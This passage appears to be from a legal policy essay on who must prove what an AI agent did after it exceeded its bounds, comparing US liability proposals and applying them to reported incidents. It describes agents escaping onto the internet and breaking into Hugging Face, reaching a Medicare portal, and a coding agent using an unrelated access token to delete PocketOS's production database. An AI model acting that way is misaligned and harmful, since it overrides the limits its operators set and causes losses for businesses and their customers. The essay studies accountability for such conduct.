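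The deployer-burden rule can settle whether a court treats an agent as having opened a file, but not whether the deployer must pay. Under negligence law, OpenAI could accept that its agents had opened a sixth dataset and still argue that it had taken reasonable care. The rule therefore has its full effect only when combined with strict liability, or with the kind of responsibility for an agent's actions that Schneier proposes.

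*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) presents *res ipsa loquitur* as a way to make defendants prove they took care. The doctrine could answer OpenAI's argument, but it wouldn't resolve the doubt about the dataset. Courts probably won't solve both problems themselves, since Calo expects them to be reluctant to impose even strict liability on AI makers. If a legislature adopted only strict liability, Hugging Face could more easily recover the cost of its rebuild, but the customer who doesn't know whether an agent opened her file still couldn't prove a claim.

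## Forms the rule could take

A legislature that wanted to give this customer a claim would have to decide which side has the burden of proof, what she must show first, how sure the court has to be, which company must answer, and what that company pays if it can't. These choices affect one another. For example, HIPAA can require a hospital to show a low probability of compromise because a hospital that fails the test only has to send notices.

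### What the claimant shows first

Access would be the easiest trigger for a customer to meet. She would show that the company ran an agent whose credential opened her file, and the company would then have to prove that the agent did not harm her. But a broad credential gives an agent access whether or not it misbehaves, so access is hardly evidence that anything went wrong. A company whose agent can open 40,000 customers' files could face 40,000 claims after a day when the agent followed its instructions exactly.

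It would be better to require evidence that the agent left its bounds, for example by ignoring an instruction, getting past a block or using a credential nobody had given it for the task. The customer will seldom know that this happened, so the requirement needs to come with a duty to report incidents. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that on 9 October 2026 a White House task force told AI companies that they must "immediately disclose incidents involving their models". The task force did not specify what would happen to a company that stayed silent, and companies have more reason to stay silent when the damages are larger.

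If an agent escapes onto the internet, the claimant should also have to connect it with her system. Otherwise every company with an unexplained break-in that week would have a claim. A request from the agent in her server's log would be enough, but many people have no such log. The deployer should therefore have to hand over its record of where the agent went as soon as anyone shows that the agent had escaped.

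### Producing evidence or persuading the court

A duty to produce evidence helps the customer if the deployer's records show whether the agent opened her file. If the records leave an 18% chance that it did, she loses, because she still has to persuade the court.

A duty to prove what an agent could not have done also needs to list the evidence required. British banks thought they could meet their burden of proof by stating that their computers had been working. A statute could instead require the agent's permissions, credentials, network routes, running times and logs, along with test results showing what share of its actions the logs record.

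*Acting with AI* addresses deployers that have no records to produce. It would require whoever controls the logging to keep tamper-evident records of prompts, tool calls, approvals and permissions. If the logs are missing or selectively designed, a court could treat that as evidence of defective design, and could draw an adverse inference or shift the burden to the party that controlled the logging. Unlike Rule 37(e), this would cover logs that never existed, and the claimant would not have to prove intent to hide anything.

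The proposal doesn't specify how far the court should go. Inferring that the design was defective wouldn't establish that the agent opened the customer's file. Shifting the burden of proof to the deployer at the ordinary civil standard wouldn't help her either, since the deployer would win even without a log. The remedy would help her only if the court presumed that the missing log would have shown the agent opening her file, or held the deployer to a stricter standard of proof.

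### How sure the court has to be

A stricter standard requires the deployer to have a better log. The table uses the earlier formula to show what share of openings a log must record before the lack of an entry clears the deployer.

| Highest remaining chance the court accepts | Log must catch, if the chance was 30% before anyone checked | Log must catch, if the chance was 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Nothing | 33% |
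| 10% | 74% | 93% |
| 5% | 88% | 96% |
| 1% | 98% | 99% |

The two sides will argue about the starting chance, which depends on what the agent was trying to do. A statute could avoid the argument by setting a standard for the log, such as requiring it to record 95% of test openings. A deployer could then check before any incident whether it complied. The log would also have to be stored where the agent couldn't change it.

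### Which company answers

Eastland quotes Ben Hayum, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, who says it is unsettled whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm or whether users share the responsibility. Several American proposals would put most of that responsibility on the developer.

The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill from 2025, covers both developers and deployers. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, a deployer is liable if it substantially modifies an AI system or intentionally misuses it. Even then, the deployer can seek dismissal if the developer is available and solvent, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, exempts deployers entirely.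 It would make developers of the most advanced models strictly liable for catastrophic harm, and victims would not have to prove a defect.

These rules make sense if the model was at fault and the developer can pay. They work less well for establishing what an agent could have accessed. If a hospital gets dismissed from the case, its patient has to sue an AI provider that may never have seen the permissions the hospital granted.

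The test in *Acting with AI*, which depends on who controlled the logging, is more useful here. The hospital would be responsible for the access records of its patient database, and the provider for the transcript. The patient shouldn't have to work out which of them failed before she gets paid. One of them could compensate her and then recover the money from the other, as already happens with some European payments.

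### What failure costs

Presuming full damages could make a deployer pay for thousands of thefts that never happened. Awarding a proportional share requires estimating how likely the thefts were, which is hard when records are poor. The cost of checking and rebuilding is easier to establish because the victim has invoices for it.

Clean-up costs alone may be too small to change what deployers do. In the worked example, a deployer that owed only clean-up costs expected to pay $0.3m if it took no precautions, slightly less than the $0.33m total with containment.

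Suppose the law charges one and a half times the clean-up cost. Taking no precautions costs the deployer $0.45m, while containment costs $0.345m ($0.3m to buy, plus an expected $0.045m for the smaller clean-up). The deployer buys containment if half of incidents do harm. If only a tenth do, containment and logging cost the deployer the same, and either is better for society than no precautions. These prices are invented, but they show that a legislature may not need full presumed damages to get deployers to take precautions.

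### What the American proposals change about proof

Hardly any current proposals address the customer's problem. The table shows what each one does about fault separately from what it does about proving the agent's actions.

| Law or proposal | Effect on proving fault or a defect | Effect on proving what the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| California's AB 316 | Removes one defence | None |
| Hawley–Murphy bill | Sets new tests for operators and developers | None in published accounts |
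| Trahan's CLAIM Act | Developer liable even if it took reasonable care | None in published accounts |
| AI LEAD Act | Court can infer a design defect | None in published accounts |
| Future of Life Institute's model bill | No need to prove a defect | None in its published provisions |
| Hiller and Sewell | Court presumes a malfunction | None directly |
| *Acting with AI* | Missing logs count as evidence of a defect | Possible adverse inference or shifted burden |

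AB 316, in force since January 2026, prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a claim merely by arguing that the system acted autonomously. Humanoid Liability, a website about the law on AI and robots, notes that a defendant can still argue that it took ordinary care, that the harm wasn't foreseeable, that the claimant was partly at fault, or that the AI didn't cause the injury. The customer therefore still has to prove that the agent opened her file. AB 316 helps her only after that, by stopping the company from blaming the agent. A Senate draft described in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) would override state AI laws and might remove even this protection.

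The Hawley–Murphy bill responds to a gap in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) explains that prosecutors must prove that a defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Nobody at OpenAI told its agents to break into Hugging Face. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing on 30 September that the reports on the intrusion would read like an indictment containing a confession if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer Johnson interviewed, thinks a company may already meet the knowledge test after a second or third incident, because by then it knows what its agents can do.

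*AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026) describes a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy that would make both operators and developers criminally and civilly liable. An operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage or loss. A developer would be liable for failing to put reasonable safeguards in place when it knew, or had reason to know, what its system could do.

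Mills doesn't mention changing the burden of proof. Such a change would hardly be possible in a criminal case, because the US Constitution requires prosecutors to prove every element of a crime. In a civil case, a claimant would ordinarily have to prove the hacking, the damage and the company's state of mind. The tests could discourage record-keeping, since a developer's own study of its agents' hacking skills would be good evidence that it knew about them.

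The bill could still help Hugging Face. The hacking law's existing definition of "loss" includes the reasonable cost of responding to an intrusion, assessing the damage and restoring systems. A company that knows an agent broke in could claim the cost of rebuilding its systems without showing what else the agent did.

Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for outsiders harmed by an AI agent to sue its developer, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. At the hearing, Ohm urged Congress to adopt a similar rule, strict liability for developers, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Neither Wu nor Stanciuc describes a presumption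 about what an agent did, so a claimant who can't show that the agent touched her data would gain nothing.

Another witness, Marius Hobbhahn, who founded the AI safety group Apollo Research, recommended that companies preserve their agents' written reasoning so that others could trace what the agents had done. This would help her more because it would create evidence, though access records would be more useful for answering her question.

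The White House prefers lawsuits to new rules. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the best way to guarantee safety is to make creators liable for what they build. This was at least a change of emphasis from the administration's March 2026 framework, which, according to The Fulcrum, urged Congress to avoid open-ended liability and opposed holding developers responsible when others misuse their tools.

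Relying on existing liability law also means accepting its burdens of proof, which favour a deployer that kept no records. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston quoted by Stanciuc, warns of another gap, where an agent might do something that would be a crime for a human and "no one could be liable under current law."

The AI LEAD Act and the presumption proposed by Hiller and Sewell would make fault easier to prove. Under the Act, a court could infer a design defect without proof of a specific one, according to Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. Hiller and Sewell want judges to adopt their presumption without waiting for a statute. A court would presume that certain AI systems are biased and opaque, and the developer or vendor could rebut this by explaining how the system decides. They build on this with a second presumption, that the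 system has discriminated, and apply both to a current employment case.

After an agent incident, the malfunction is often obvious, and the doubt is about what happened next. A rule for agents would therefore have to presume something about those later events, such as that the agent opened every file it could open.

### Two forms of the rule, applied to three incidents

A legislature could combine strict liability with one of two forms of the deployer-burden rule. Either form would apply once a claimant showed that an agent had departed from its instructions and could have reached her data.

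Under the strict form, the deployer must persuade the court that the agent could not have done the harm, or pay full presumed damages. The deployer may rely on a tested limit on what the agent could do, but not on a log that merely has no record of the harm. It may also rely on inspecting the item itself, since it would be absurd to presume tampering with a software package whose digest still matches.

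Under the limited form, the deployer has 30 days after learning of the incident to produce the listed records. The claimant must still show that harm was more likely than not. If the deployer fails to produce the records, it pays for the claimant's reasonable checking and rebuilding, even if she can't show that the agent touched anything.

**Hugging Face.** Under the strict form, OpenAI could rule out tampering with the published software, but not that its agents had read private data on the production machines they controlled or any data the keys they found would unlock. The owners of a sixth private dataset would win even if there were no trace of an intrusion into it. Most of what Hugging Face hosts is public and reading it harms nobody, so the court would have to presume no loss from reading it.

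Under the limited form, Hugging Face would recover the cost of its rebuild because it could prove that the agents had broken in. Hugging Face and the owners of the five known datasets could also claim for any losses they could prove. The owners of the sixth dataset would lose unless OpenAI's records showed that an agent had probably opened it. But if the statutory list included the time of each action, OpenAI would have failed to produce a required record and would have to pay for those owners' checks.

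The records would have come too late to save Hugging Face much work. OpenAI linked its agents to the intrusion on 20 July, so it would have had until 19 August to provide the records, and Hugging Face was rebuilding machines before then.

**The Medicare portal.** If Australian law contained the strict form of the rule, a patient's claim would depend on whether the agent could have got from the statistics portal to her records. If the two systems were properly separated, OpenAI should win. But Services Australia has the evidence of that separation, so OpenAI would have to prove a limit that someone else built and may not want to describe in public. A strict rule would need to give the deployer a right to obtain such evidence from the organisation that holds it.

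If the separation proved weak, the presumed damages could be very large, although the agent may have done no more than write a small test file. Medicare covers more than 25 million people, so even $10 each would come to over $250m.

Under the limited form, the patient would probably lose, and Services Australia could recover what it reasonably spent on investigating. OpenAI had documented the episode by 12 August and emailed the agency on 10 September, 29 days later. If it had attached the records to that email, it could have just met a 30-day deadline that started on 12 August. A deadline like HIPAA's, which starts when a diligent company would have noticed the episode, might have expired in July.

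PocketOS is a small American company that makes software for car-rental businesses. In April 2026 its founder, Jer Crane, described how a coding agent had deleted the company's production database. The agent was Cursor, running one of Anthropic's Claude models. While working on a routine task in a test environment, it ran into a problem with its credentials, found an access token in an unrelated file, and used the token to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. Railway kept the volume's backups on the same volume, so they were deleted too. The deletion took nine seconds. Railway later recovered the data.

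According to Crane, PocketOS had created the token to manage internet domain names, and hadn't realised that it could also delete storage.

PocketOS was the deployer because it had set the agent running. It was also the first victim, but the deployer-burden rule wouldn't help it, since it can't claim against itself. It would have to sue Cursor, Anthropic or Railway under ordinary liability law. It wouldn't need a presumption about the deletion, because everyone could see that the database was gone.

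A rental business that uses PocketOS might reasonably ask whether the agent had also copied its drivers' details. Under the strict form of the rule, PocketOS would have to show that the token couldn't have been used for this. That would be difficult if the token was as powerful as Crane found. A small company could go bankrupt even if nobody had copied the details, and it would then be unable to pay the judgment its customers had won.

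Under the limited form, PocketOS would produce the agent's transcript, the token's permissions and whatever request logs it could get from Railway. If these showed only one request, the deletion, its customers would have good evidence that the agent had done nothing else with their drivers' data. They could still claim for bookings lost during the outage. In California, AB 316 would stop PocketOS, Cursor and Anthropic from defending against such a claim by blaming the agent.

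### What each party would have bought

The table gives a plausible guess at how each organisation would have prepared if it had known which form applied.

| Organisation | Strict form | Limited form |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, before July | Separate credentials for each run, several independent barriers, fewer tests with safeguards off | Timed logs outside the agents' reach |
| Hugging Face | Less recording of its own, since OpenAI pays for the gaps | Good logs, to prove what the agents did |
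| OpenAI, before June | A short list of sites the research agent could visit | Faster review of its agents' transcripts |
| Services Australia | Little change | Longer retention of server logs |
| PocketOS | Insurance, or no coding agent | Copies of its agent and hosting logs |

The strict form would do more to improve containment at OpenAI, which could afford it, but it would also give victims less reason to keep records. That would be a loss, because Hugging Face's own logs were indispensable after the July intrusion. A legislature could reduce that loss by also requiring claimants to produce the records they have.

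Neither form would necessarily have saved PocketOS's database. The most useful precaution would have been a token that could manage only domain names, but PocketOS could have used one only if Railway offered it. PocketOS could have kept a backup with another company. It could also have kept the token out of the agent's reach, though it had less reason to when it didn't know what the token could do. *Acting with AI* proposes a confirmation step before any irreversible action. Building that step is mainly the toolmaker's job, but the host could require one too.

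A rule that made PocketOS answer for everything the token allowed would therefore put much of the pressure on the wrong company. PocketOS should have to account for where it left the token, Railway for what the token could do, and Cursor for whether its agent asked before deleting anything. Each company could produce evidence about its own part far more easily than about the others'.
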